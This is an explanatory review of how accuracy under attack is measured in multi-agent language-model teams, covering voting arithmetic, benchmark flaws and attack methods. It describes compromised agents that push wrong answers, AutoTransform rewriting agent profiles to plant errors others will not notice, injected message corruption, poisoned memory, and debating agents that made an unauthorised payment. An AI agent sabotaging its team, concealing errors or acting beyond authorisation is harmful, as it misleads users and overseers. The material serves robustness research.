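# Measuring accuracy under attack in multi-agent language-model pipelines

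## What does it mean to measure accuracy under attack?

Accuracy under attack is the share of test questions that an AI system still answers correctly while somebody is trying to make it fail. Researchers measure it for various systems, including teams of language models, the technology behind chatbots. The models in a team work on the same task, exchange messages and deliver one answer. A team can catch mistakes that a single model would miss, but it can also spread them, because one corrupted member may mislead the others or tip the final decision. To measure the damage, researchers give the team questions with known answers, corrupt part of the team on purpose, and count how many answers are still right.

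A multi-agent pipeline is a group of two or more agents that pass messages to one another to produce one answer. Each agent is a language model with a role and instructions, and other agents or the final answer depend on its output. An agent's backbone model is the language model that runs it, and all the agents in a pipeline may share the same one.

Suppose five agents have to work out how many rolls a baker made if she filled 12 trays with 8 rolls each and had 15 left over. Four agents answer 111. One forgets the leftovers and answers 96. The team votes, and its answer is 111.

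These five agents never talk to one another. In many pipelines agents do, often over several rounds of debate in which each agent reads the others' answers and may revise its own. The pattern of who can send messages to whom is called the topology. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, lists complete graphs (every agent can message every other), chains, rings, trees and stars among the common ones. The aggregation rule then turns the agents' outputs into one answer. It may be a majority vote, a judge (a further model that reads the answers and decides), or the output of whichever agent comes last. This rule affects how much influence an attacker has over the answer. An attacker who controls the last agent of a chain controls the answer, while one who controls a single agent in a five-way vote has only one of the five votes.

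### The vote by hand

Suppose each of the five agents is right on 80% of such problems, independently of the others. The team is right whenever at least three agents are. All five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.3277. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096, since any of the five may be the one that is wrong. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048. These probabilities sum to 0.942, so the team is right 94.2% of the time, well above the 80% for each agent.

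The gain is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states for an odd number of independent, equally reliable voters choosing between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time, the chance of a correct majority rises towards certainty as the group grows. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives the general form of the sum above.

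Suppose the experimenter compromises one of the five agents, making it adversarial or faulty, so that it always votes for the wrong answer. The team is then right only if at least three of the other four are, which happens with probability 0.4096 + 0.4096, or 81.9%. This is barely better than one honest agent working alone. With two compromised agents, all three honest ones must be right, so the team's accuracy falls to 0.8³, or 51.2%, and the user would do much better to ask a single honest agent. The second compromised agent lowers accuracy by 30.7 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for the first.

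This arithmetic assumes that every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, but on a maths problem honest agents can make different mistakes, and then two correct votes may be enough to win. Suppose the most popular answer wins, a random draw settles ties, and no two honest agents make the same mistake. The team's accuracy is then 70.4% if two compromised agents back the same wrong number, and 91.5% if they back different ones.

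Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, found the same ordering in real debates among five agents, three of them compromised. Of the questions the agents had answered correctly without attack, they got 28.30% wrong when the three pushed a shared wrong answer and 11.32% wrong when each of the three chose its own. In a plain vote, three colluding agents would have won every time. One likely reason they did not is that an orchestrator, a model that reads the final answers together with the evidence for them, made the decision. On one question in a related test, three agents with fabricated documents answered "Clarke", two with clean documents answered "Clauser", and the orchestrator correctly returned "Clauser".

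### Four accuracies

Developers can add a defence to the pipeline, such as a detector that looks for suspicious agents and mutes them. The attack and the defence can each be on or off, so there are four situations to measure. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the pipeline answers correctly with no attack and no defence. Attacked accuracy is the share with an attack but no defence. Defended accuracy is the share with both, and defended clean accuracy is the share with the defence but no attack.

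The voting team can supply all four. A hypothetical defence mutes exactly one agent before every vote. It always mutes the compromised agent if there is one, and otherwise mutes an honest agent at random. The remaining four agents vote, and a coin toss settles ties.

| | No defence | Defence running |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Clean accuracy: 94.2% | Defended clean accuracy: 89.6% |
| One compromised agent | Attacked accuracy: 81.9% | Defended accuracy: 89.6% |

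This imaginary defence catches the culprit every time, but it still does not bring the team back to 94.2%, because four voters are less accurate than five. When there is no attack, it lowers accuracy by 4.6 points. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the defence raises accuracy by 7.7 points and recommend it to everybody, but whether that is good advice depends on how often attacks happen.

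A published result is hard to interpret if any one of the four figures is missing. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams facing planted instructions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scored 84.58% without a defence and 87.95% with the paper's defence. Its main results table has no row for teams that were not attacked, so readers can't tell from that table whether the attack lowered accuracy a lot or hardly at all. Accuracy under attack without a defence matters for a similar reason. A defended accuracy of 90% is impressive if the attack would have reduced an undefended team to 40%, but it means very little if that team would still have scored 89%.

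Defended clean accuracy describes ordinary use, but it is the figure most often missing. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, points out that almost all the traffic an agent sees is benign, while most papers on defences for agents' memory report little beyond how well the defence stops attacks. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed with no attack present from 69.0% to 41.5%. In Bhowmik's own tests of four memory defences on a single agent, none detectably reduced accuracy, but the margins of error ran from 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

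Defences are a particular concern in multi-agent teams because many of them work by silencing members. The detector in *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) scores every agent in every round and blocks a fixed number of the lowest scorers, whether or not anyone is attacking, so every agent it blocks in a clean run is honest. Other detectors wait for a suspicious sign but misread it. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports that three defences mistakenly flagged 5%, 23% and 33% of honest agents on GSM8K. A team can survive losing a voter, but it may not survive losing a specialist. In the same paper, five agents with separate jobs answered questions that required several steps of reading, and a defence that isolated flagged agents cut the share of runs that produced any final answer from 96% to 68%.

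### Where real agents depart from the arithmetic

Language models learn from similar text by similar methods and tend to get the same questions wrong, so the hand calculation is wrong to assume that agents err independently. The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation ρ between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents are always right and wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average ρ of 0.464 among 15 models on a mix of questions that included GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At that correlation, two agents that each err on 20% of questions would both err on 11.4% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

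Extra voters then add less and less. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N agents, each right with probability p, as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. N correlated voters therefore carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With Chen's figure for ρ, five voters are equivalent to 1.75 independent voters, and no number of voters is equivalent to more than 2.2. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a similar finding from other work, that a panel of nine leading models used as judges carries about as much information as two independent votes.

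On 3.3% of the questions, all 15 of Chen's models were wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. Five independent agents, each 80% accurate, would all be wrong on 0.03% of questions. Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer, which makes that answer more likely to win a vote. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement than this, up to 97% for one closely related pair, and more agreement among accurate models.

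Teams of models can fall short of the accuracy that independent majority voting predicts. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-3B answered 85.14% of GSM8K correctly alone and 87.04% as a team of five debating copies. Five independent voters of that quality would have reached 97.4%. However, the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B went from 62.77% alone to 75.13% with five agents, slightly above the predicted 72.9%. Its wrong answers may have been scattered, so that the correct answer could win without a majority, or the debate itself may have helped.

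Correlation between agents can make a team look robust to attack. If five agents are always right and wrong together, and their clean accuracy is 80%, it stays at 80% even with two of them compromised, because the three honest agents still form a majority. The attack causes no drop only because voting had never made the team more accurate than a single agent. A small drop under attack is therefore weak evidence of a good design unless it is reported with the clean accuracy and the accuracy of a single agent.

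Agents also persuade one another, which a vote without discussion leaves out. An honest agent is infected if it starts out right and other agents' messages lead it to a wrong answer. Suppose one compromised agent infects one in eight of the honest agents that start out right. The honest agents' accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and the team's falls from 81.9% to 65.2%, even though the attacker still casts only one vote.

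How often this happens varies widely between experiments. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Amayuelas and colleagues in which one adversarial agent among three lowered the team's accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Persuasion may not explain the whole drop. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and vote without communicating, replacing one with an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer lowers the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 64.0%, or 25.6 points. In Liu and colleagues' own five-agent debates, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

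Agents can also persuade one another without an attacker. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared three copies of a model that debated with three copies that reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the copies that worked alone. In three-round debates, accuracy rose by about one point over a simple vote for two of the three models tested, with no clear gain for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than among the copies that worked alone.

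That control group matters because an agent may change its mind for reasons unrelated to its peers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied panels of models acting as judges, which become far more unanimous after one round of debate. Asking each judge to reconsider without peers reproduced 79.6% of that increase. Counting every switched answer as persuasion therefore overstates how often agents persuade each other.

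Compromised agents are also less reliably wrong than assumed in the arithmetic. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested three-agent voting teams in which some agents received a false fact. On ETHICS, a set of moral judgement questions, teams running the model GPT-OSS-120B lost 17.5 points with one misinformed agent and 46.5 points with all three misinformed, but even then they were right 42.1% of the time.

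### Why the questions have known answers

Measuring accuracy under attack requires judging thousands of answers as right or wrong. For school maths problems or multiple-choice exams, a short script can compare the team's answers with the key, which makes large tests easy to run. Researchers also don't have to decide whether a given message or action is harmful, which is a harder question and one on which reasonable people may disagree.

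The script needs some care. Feng and Pan convert equivalent expressions to a common form, so that 12/4 counts as 3. Chen had to regrade every answer after finding that an earlier script, which looked for the first letter that could be a choice, had mismeasured one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. That error is larger than many of the attack effects researchers are trying to measure.

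Accuracy under attack is easy to score, but it measures only whether answers stay right and leaves out what the agents read, disclosed or did along the way. Yang and colleagues go further and argue that a loss of accuracy is a security failure only if it breaks some property the system was supposed to protect.

In tests of harmful action, by contrast, researchers check whether agents do something nobody authorised. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) counts an attack as successful when the agent follows the attacker's planted instructions or behaves unsafely. The two kinds of test can give opposite results. Liu and colleagues found that debate cut the success rate of poisoned-document attacks on answer accuracy to 74% of the single-agent rate. But in an office task that authorised only a change of address, five debating agents persuaded one another to make a payment that a single agent under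 the same attack never made.

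## Which benchmarks are used, and what can each one show?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so different systems can attempt the same work. Papers on the design of agent teams mostly use the same six: GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith and AQuA for mathematics, MMLU for knowledge across many subjects, and HumanEval for programming. Researchers built all six between the mid-2010s and 2021 to test single models, not agents that mislead one another. The apparent damage from an attack depends partly on the answer format, errors in the answer keys and the age of the questions.

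### The six sets of questions

GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school maths problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the answer is the total, 72. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the set in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and wrote that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. Current papers usually test on 1,319 of them. Grading checks only the final number, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), for example, requires an exact match. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, so an attack that corrupts the reasoning but not the number doesn't lower measured accuracy.

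Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) built SVAMP because they suspected that maths solvers were getting word problems right without using the question. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, they deleted the question from the problems in two older benchmarks and left only the story. The best solver still got 64.4% of one set and 77.7% of the other right. They then rewrote 100 simple problems in various ways to make 1,000 new ones. In their opening example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives 3 to Mary. One version asks how many pens Jack has now (5) and another asks how many Mary has (8). Other versions add an irrelevant number. The best solver of the time scored 43.8% on the new problems.

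MultiArith is an older and simpler benchmark of 600 problems. Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, collected them from a website of school worksheets, with 100 problems for each of six combinations of operations. One example asks how many books Gwen has if she fills three shelves with mysteries and five with picture books, with nine books on each shelf. Their system solved 45.2% of the problems, and an earlier system solved 2.3%.

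AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra questions with five options each. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) built the dataset by collecting 34,202 questions of the kind found in graduate admission exams, then paying crowd workers to write about 70,000 similar ones. One example is finding the probability that two cards drawn together from a pack are both kings (1/221). Agent papers use only the 254-question test portion.

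MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is much broader, with about 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One physics question asks how fast a ball accelerates just after somebody throws it downwards, without air resistance. The answer is 9.8 m/s², the same as for a dropped ball, but "more than 9.8" is a tempting wrong option.

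HumanEval tests whether a model can write working code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 Python tasks by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. One easy task is to write a function that returns the length of a string. A program runs the submitted function on test inputs, 7.7 per task on average, and the function must return the correct output for each. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of tasks solved on the first attempt.

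The table shows how many questions *RADAR* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took from each benchmark, and its agents' scores without an attack. The RADAR method designs a topology for each question. The backbone model is GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024.

| Benchmark | Questions | Form of answer | Blind guessing | One GPT-4o-mini agent | RADAR's team of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
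| GSM8K | 1,319 | Number | Near 0% | 87.45% | 92.51% |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | Number | Near 0% | 86.67% | 93.26% |
| MultiArith | 600 | Number | Near 0% | 96.85% | 98.81% |
| AQuA | 254 | One of five options | 20% | 78.92% | 82.84% |
| MMLU | 153 | One of four options | 25% | 78.54% | 83.66% |
| HumanEval | 164 | Code | Near 0% | 87.08% | 91.28% |

Guessing from the numbers in a maths problem can score above zero. Patel and colleagues found that always applying the most common formula solves 11.7% of SVAMP. On a problem with two numbers and one operation, choosing at random among adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing would be right about a quarter of the time, the same as guessing on MMLU.

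### How six benchmarks became the custom

*G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), another method for designing topologies, used these six benchmarks, and RADAR used them again two years later with the same number of questions from each. The benchmarks are convenient because the questions are short and a program can grade every answer. They are also hard to replace, because RADAR's main results table compares 20 other methods on them, and anyone who switched to new questions would have to rerun all of those methods.

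*G-Designer* and *RADAR* use all six benchmarks only to measure clean accuracy. When they compare their own method with its rivals with compromised agents, they report results on only 153 MMLU questions, so their main tables do not show robustness on all six benchmarks. Each of the 153 questions is worth 0.65 percentage points. *G-Designer* reports that its accuracy fell by 0.3 points under attack, which is less than one question. In *RADAR*, the complete graph lost 4.47 points, or about seven questions, and a rival learned topology lost 1.05 points, or fewer than two questions. The section on sample sizes discusses how far chance could produce such gaps.

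Other papers use other parts of MMLU. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) uses the high school mathematics and statistics questions, and *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) uses the mathematics subjects. These are multiple-choice tests of calculation, so we learn little from attacks on them about how agents defend a fact of history or law. Papers also differ in how many MultiArith problems they use. Alavi and colleagues tested on 180, while RADAR and G-Designer used all 600.

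The choice of MMLU subjects can change which team looks best. *G-Designer* compared a simple chain of four GPT-4 agents with GPTSwarm, a more elaborate team whose connections and prompts are tuned automatically, with neither under attack. They did about equally well on high school biology, although GPTSwarm used roughly 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On college mathematics, GPTSwarm scored 8.75 points higher. Two papers that each tested only one of these subjects could therefore truthfully report opposite conclusions about whether GPTSwarm's added complexity is worthwhile on MMLU.

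### What the form of the answer does to an attack

A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so compromised agents can end up choosing the same one without coordinating, and honest agents that make a mistake may choose it too. Wrong answers are more scattered on questions that ask for a number.

The previous section's five-agent vote, with two agents compromised, shows how much this could matter. On a four-option question, an honest agent that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. When the answer is a number, wrong answers match only if the attackers have agreed on one, as before.

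| Form of answer | No attack | Attackers choose separately | Attackers agree on an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 94.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Four options | 97.1% | 72.5% | 64.0% |
| Free number | 99.5% | 91.5% | 70.4% |

If the attackers choose their wrong answers separately, the team loses 8 points of accuracy when the answer is a free number and almost 25 when there are four options, even though the honest agents are equally good in both cases. Agreeing on the same wrong answer takes the attackers no extra effort, and it lowers the team's accuracy by another 21 points on free numbers and 8.5 on four-option questions. A paper therefore has to report whether its compromised agents shared a target, especially if it uses GSM8K, where the answers are free numbers.

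*G-Designer* reports clean and attacked accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K for five versions of its system, the full one and four with a component removed. Under attack, GSM8K accuracy fell by between 2.5 and 5.4 points, while MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 0.9 and rose by 0.7 in one version. The arithmetic of voting would suggest a larger fall on MMLU, but G-Designer's teams do not vote. A summariser reads the discussion and writes the final answer, so one convincing error in a long calculation may do more harm than one wrong vote would. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and length of reasoning, and the MMLU sample is only about a ninth the size of the GSM8K sample. A cleaner experiment would give the same team the same questions with and without the answer options. AQuA would suit this well, since most of its questions make sense without the options.

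Correct guesses also make an attack look less damaging on multiple-choice benchmarks. If a team gets 90% of questions right on either benchmark, and the same attack makes it answer at random on 40% of those, its accuracy falls to 54% on GSM8K, where random answers are almost never right. On MMLU it falls only to 63%, because a quarter of the random answers are right.

However, a deliberate attacker can push a team's accuracy below the guessing rate, because the attacker avoids the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran teams of five small agents, three of them adversarial, on four-option mathematics and statistics questions. When an ordinary coordinator combined the answers, accuracy was 20.5% with Llama 3.2, 17.5% with Qwen2.5 and 12% with Mistral, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the shortfall may come from answers that named no valid option, but scores this low suggest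 that the adversaries were steering the teams towards wrong answers rather than just confusing them. The paper's defence, which gives more weight to agents with a good record, raised the Mistral team's accuracy from 12% to 21%, which is still below chance.

Answer options can also help honest agents. An agent whose calculation gives a number that is not on the list can detect its mistake, and it can sometimes check another agent's answer by substituting it into the problem. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* includes questions that are naturally solved by trying each option in turn. Some wrong options are also too implausible to be convincing. The paper's question about the ratio of two trains' speeds offers 3/88 and 2/2 alongside the correct 3/2. A compromised agent would have difficulty arguing for 3/88, whereas on a free-answer question it could choose the most plausible wrong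 number.

On code benchmarks, agents can't simply vote on the text of their answers, because two correct programs rarely look alike. A pipeline has to rely on a judge, the last agent's output or some way of comparing what the programs do. It can also run the code. *G-Designer* gives a Python compiler to agents in the role of programmer, and an agent that sees a function crash has evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive any other agent is. HumanEval results therefore test a different defence when a team can run code than when it can only read it. The tests used for grading must stay outside the pipeline, because agents that can run them can check their answers against the grading criteria before submitting.

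Running code is a more reliable way to check it than having a model read it. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave a GPT-4o-mini judge the reference solution, the test functions and the team's code, and the judge still often gave full marks to programs that did not work. Their defence learns which agents to trust from these marks, so the judge's errors can lead it to trust the wrong agents. On 50 HumanEval tasks, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion with adversarial agents, while the defended teams solved 16% when arranged in a chain and 12% when connected at random. The defence did badly here largely because the judge was unreliable.

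The same paper used a model to grade GSM8K answers and allowed partial credit. For agents that worked without communicating, it reports 57.6% of answers fully correct and a further 9.9% partly correct. Exact matching has no "partly correct" category, so readers should check the grading rule before comparing GSM8K figures across papers.

### Wrong keys and weak tests

Benchmarks often include some questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. Cobbe and colleagues estimated from how often workers' answers agreed that under 2% of GSM8K problems had a serious fault, which could still mean up to 26 of the 1,319 test questions. The estimated error rate is higher for MMLU. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck and correct a sample of its questions, known as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contained errors, and found errors in 57%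 of the virology questions they examined.

AQuA's problems come partly from how its makers built it. *MathQA* (2019) found that many of its questions were near-duplicates, because crowd workers had started from existing questions and changed the story or the numbers. Cobbe and colleagues also criticise the quality of AQuA's written solutions, citing an estimate that around 30% of MathQA, a cleaned-up portion of AQuA, still had inconsistencies. These findings describe the full collections, so AQuA's 254 test questions may be better or worse.

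Errors in the answer key usually make an attack look a little weaker. Suppose a team's true accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, and the key marks the right answer wrong on 6.49% of questions. If no wrong answer happens to match a faulty key, measured accuracy falls from 88.8% to 70.1%, a drop of 18.7 points instead of the true 20. That difference is tolerable, but key errors are a bigger problem when researchers compare small drops near the top of the scale. If a team scores 98% on GSM8K, the missing two points may come entirely from errors in the key.

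Faulty answer keys can also reverse the roles of compromised and honest agents. Researchers often tell a compromised agent to argue for something other than the keyed answer. If the key is wrong, the agent may argue for the correct answer. An honest agent that switches to this answer then counts as infected, even though it has corrected its mistake.

An attack on the wording of the question can create new errors of this kind. Alavi and colleagues added realistic spelling mistakes to a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which earns her $18. The altered text changed "with four" to "Width four" and made it unclear who ate the three eggs. The model's response had the ducks eating them, ignored the muffins and gave the answer as $26. The scorer counts this as a successful attack, but a careful person might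 also have had trouble with the text. If an attack alters the wording enough, it changes the question, and the original answer is no longer the right one to score against.

For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) checked questions from 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith, and removed or corrected the faulty ones to make "platinum" versions. Even leading models failed some of the simple problems that remained. A robustness study could use these versions with very little extra work, and a drop of one or two points in accuracy would then be easier to interpret.

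HumanEval grades programs by running tests, but some wrong programs pass them. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Jiawei Liu and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, a tool that generated about 80 times as many tests for the same tasks. With the added tests, GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. Gaps in the tests matter more under attack than in ordinary use because a saboteur, unlike a careless programmer, can choose to make a function fail only on unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number. If the original tests don't include those inputs, the attack succeeds without lowering the benchmark score.

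### Answers the models may already know

All six benchmarks have been on the public internet for years, and language models train on text from the internet. Some of the questions were public before they became benchmarks. MultiArith came from a worksheet site, and many AQuA questions came from exam-practice sites. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* describes an early precaution. The researchers searched for training problems that closely resembled the test problems and removed them by hand, which nobody can do for the training data of a modern language model.

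One way to detect leakage is to write fresh questions of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, creating GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, while many of the leading models showed little sign of a gap. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and tended to fall when the numbers changed. It dropped by up to 65% when they added one sentence that seemed relevant but was not. The drops from the added sentence are mainly about distraction, and a model can be easily distracted without having memorised anything.

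Agents can look harder to persuade than they are if benchmark questions have leaked into their training data. Suppose an honest agent has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and never changes them, but a compromised colleague talks it out of a correct answer on 25% of the rest. The experimenter would see the agent change its mind on 20% of all questions, while the rate on new questions would be 25%. The agent resists on the memorised questions because it already knows the answers and doesn't need to judge its colleague's argument.

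Memorization could also make a team look less robust than it is. An agent that recalls the answer but can't derive it has no reasoning to defend it with, and might give in more easily than one that solved the problem itself. Either bias can be tested by running the same attack on the original questions and on versions with new numbers, then comparing the drops in accuracy. If the drop is much larger on the new versions, memorization was probably protecting the team.

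### Easy questions and old models

Most of these benchmarks have become easy. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that a model trained by the ordinary method would need 10¹⁶ parameters (adjustable numbers) to solve 80% of GSM8K, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had. *RADAR* reports that a single GPT-4o-mini agent scores 87.45% on GSM8K. A benchmark is saturated when good systems score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer show which is better. MultiArith is the clearest case, since a single GPT-4o-mini agent misses only about 19 of its 600 problems, leaving a team very little to improve.

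MultiArith is a very easy test of robustness under attack. A clean score of 97% can still fall a long way, but easy questions are harder for an attacker to exploit, because an agent that can redo the whole calculation in two lines has little reason to trust another agent that disagrees. Alavi and colleagues saw something similar when they corrupted the questions and let up to 25 copies of a model vote. Noise had little effect on MultiArith, where accuracy levelled off at about five agents, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, it did damage that adding agents could not repair.

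Stronger backbone models also shrink a team's advantage over a single agent. On its 153 MMLU questions, *RADAR* gained 5.12 points over a single agent with GPT-4o-mini but only 1.35, or about two questions, with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 90.81% alone. If a team adds so little in normal conditions, a small drop under attack can eliminate its advantage.

This helps explain why robustness papers so often use small or old models. Ebrahimi and colleagues say they chose models with 3 to 7 billion parameters because stronger ones such as GPT-4 resist adversarial agents well, while small ones lose a lot of accuracy, leaving a defence some accuracy to recover. They also say they could not afford to experiment much with stronger judges.

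Using a team of agents multiplies the cost of running a benchmark, because every agent reads what several others have written. *G-Designer* reports that running MMLU with GPT-3.5, already a cheap model at the time, cost $0.52 for five agents in a chain and $41.42 for twenty agents in GPTSwarm. Each figure covers one design on one benchmark, so testing a dozen designs under several attacks, with repeats, soon becomes expensive. Using a newer model would also make the results harder to compare with those in older papers.

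These are sensible reasons for an experimenter, but they limit what the results can support. If researchers pick a model because attacks work on it, successful attacks are the expected result. The experiment can still show that one defence recovers more accuracy than another for that model, but it provides much less evidence about how vulnerable a team of current models would be.

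## How is the attack introduced, and what is the result compared with?

An experimenter can lower a team's accuracy on the same questions by misspelling the question, giving one agent hostile instructions, altering a message between two agents or planting a false document. Each method represents a different kind of attacker. How bad the damage looks also depends on the comparison. With one compromised agent, the five-agent vote described earlier scored well below the clean team but slightly above a single honest agent.

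### Where the experimenter intervenes

An attacker who controls only the question can change what the agents read but not the agents themselves. Alavi and colleagues, for example, added spelling mistakes to maths problems. Every agent reads the same damaged text, so many may make the same mistake, and a vote removes only the mistakes that differ between agents. The drop in accuracy mostly reflects how well the backbone model handles damaged text, and a single agent would probably show much of the same drop.

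In the evaluation works that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the most common attacker is one of the team's own agents. Researchers can create one by rewriting an agent's role instructions so that it works against the others. This represents a case where someone hostile has taken over the agent or supplied it, and the latter could happen when a company builds a pipeline from other firms' agents. The remaining agents keep their instructions and connections. The drop in accuracy then combines several effects, because the team has one fewer honest contributor, a hostile answer may enter the vote, and the hostile agent may persuade others.

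An attack's name doesn't reliably show where it enters the pipeline. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a "prompt attack" on GSM8K that changes one agent's instructions and leaves the maths problem unchanged. In one version, the agent ignores the other agents and keeps its earlier judgement. In the other, it gives a random number with a convincing explanation. The earlier judgement may well be correct, so the first version mainly tests what the team loses when one agent ignores the rest. Only the second version reliably gives the other agents a wrong answer.

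An attacker who controls the connection between two agents can change a message after an honest agent has sent it. Both agents follow their instructions, so a defence that blocks the apparent culprit blocks an honest agent. Shi and colleagues therefore discard the altered message and ask the sender to write it again. The drop in accuracy depends on how much the team relies on that connection and how carefully the receiver checks messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies such faults with matched executions, which make it easier to attribute a changed answer to the changed message.

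Attacks through memory or tool output also leave the agents honest. The attacker controls a document, a stored note or a search result, and the agent that reads it can reject it. The drop in accuracy depends on how far the agent trusts the source and whether it finds better evidence. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that a later tool call may contradict the planted error before the error does any harm, afterwards, or never. Two runs can therefore contain the same error and end in the same wrong answer, even though only one of the agents saw evidence against the error in time to correct it.

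Shi and colleagues tested several of these attacks. Without a defence, accuracy was 84.58% under planted instructions, 77.65% under altered messages, 52.73% under poisoned memory and 40.15% under attacks through tools. Each attack ran on a different set of questions, so the tool tasks may simply have been harder. Without clean accuracies, readers can't tell whether tools are the weakest point.

### AutoTransform and AutoInject

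Writing hostile instructions by hand for every role is slow and doesn't let the experimenter control how often the agent errs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) automated the work with two methods in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*.

AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's profile, the text that sets out its role. The model identifies the agent's task, lists ways of getting it wrong that other agents are unlikely to notice, and then builds these into the profile. The agent still does the same job. For example, a coder still writes code, but the code should now contain mistakes.

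AutoInject corrupts the messages an agent sends without changing the agent itself. One parameter sets the probability that AutoInject selects a given message. The other sets the share of lines or sentences in a selected message that it replaces with faulty versions written by a language model. With the defaults of 1.0 and 0.2, AutoInject alters every message and would replace four lines of a 20-line program.

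The product of the two parameters gives the average share of corrupted text, but very different attacks can have the same product. With the first parameter at 0.2, an agent that sends five messages has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of having none of them corrupted. Raising the second parameter makes the errors easier to spot. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6 and kept the first at 0.2, three of their six systems became more accurate. They explain that the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

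An injected error can improve the answer. In one example, an agent's program for computing Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake, and AutoInject added another. A second agent noticed only the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both.

A different weakness of AutoTransform is that some rewritten agents made no mistakes because they had to avoid notice. Others gradually stopped following their hostile instructions as the conversation grew longer, and made corrections when other agents asked for them.

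The method of attack affects comparisons between backbone models. AutoTransform lowered average performance by 11.42 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.22 with GPT-4o, while AutoInject lowered it by 12.12 and 11.28 points. GPT-4o teams therefore look much more fragile than GPT-3.5 teams under AutoTransform, but slightly less fragile under AutoInject. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drop under AutoTransform to GPT-4o's ability to follow instructions, including hostile ones. An experimenter comparing how well honest agents resist should run the compromised agent on the same model throughout.

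### Checking that the attack took place

Accuracy stays the same whether the team resists an attack or the attack never happens, so an experimenter who doesn't check that the attack occurred will count both cases as robustness.

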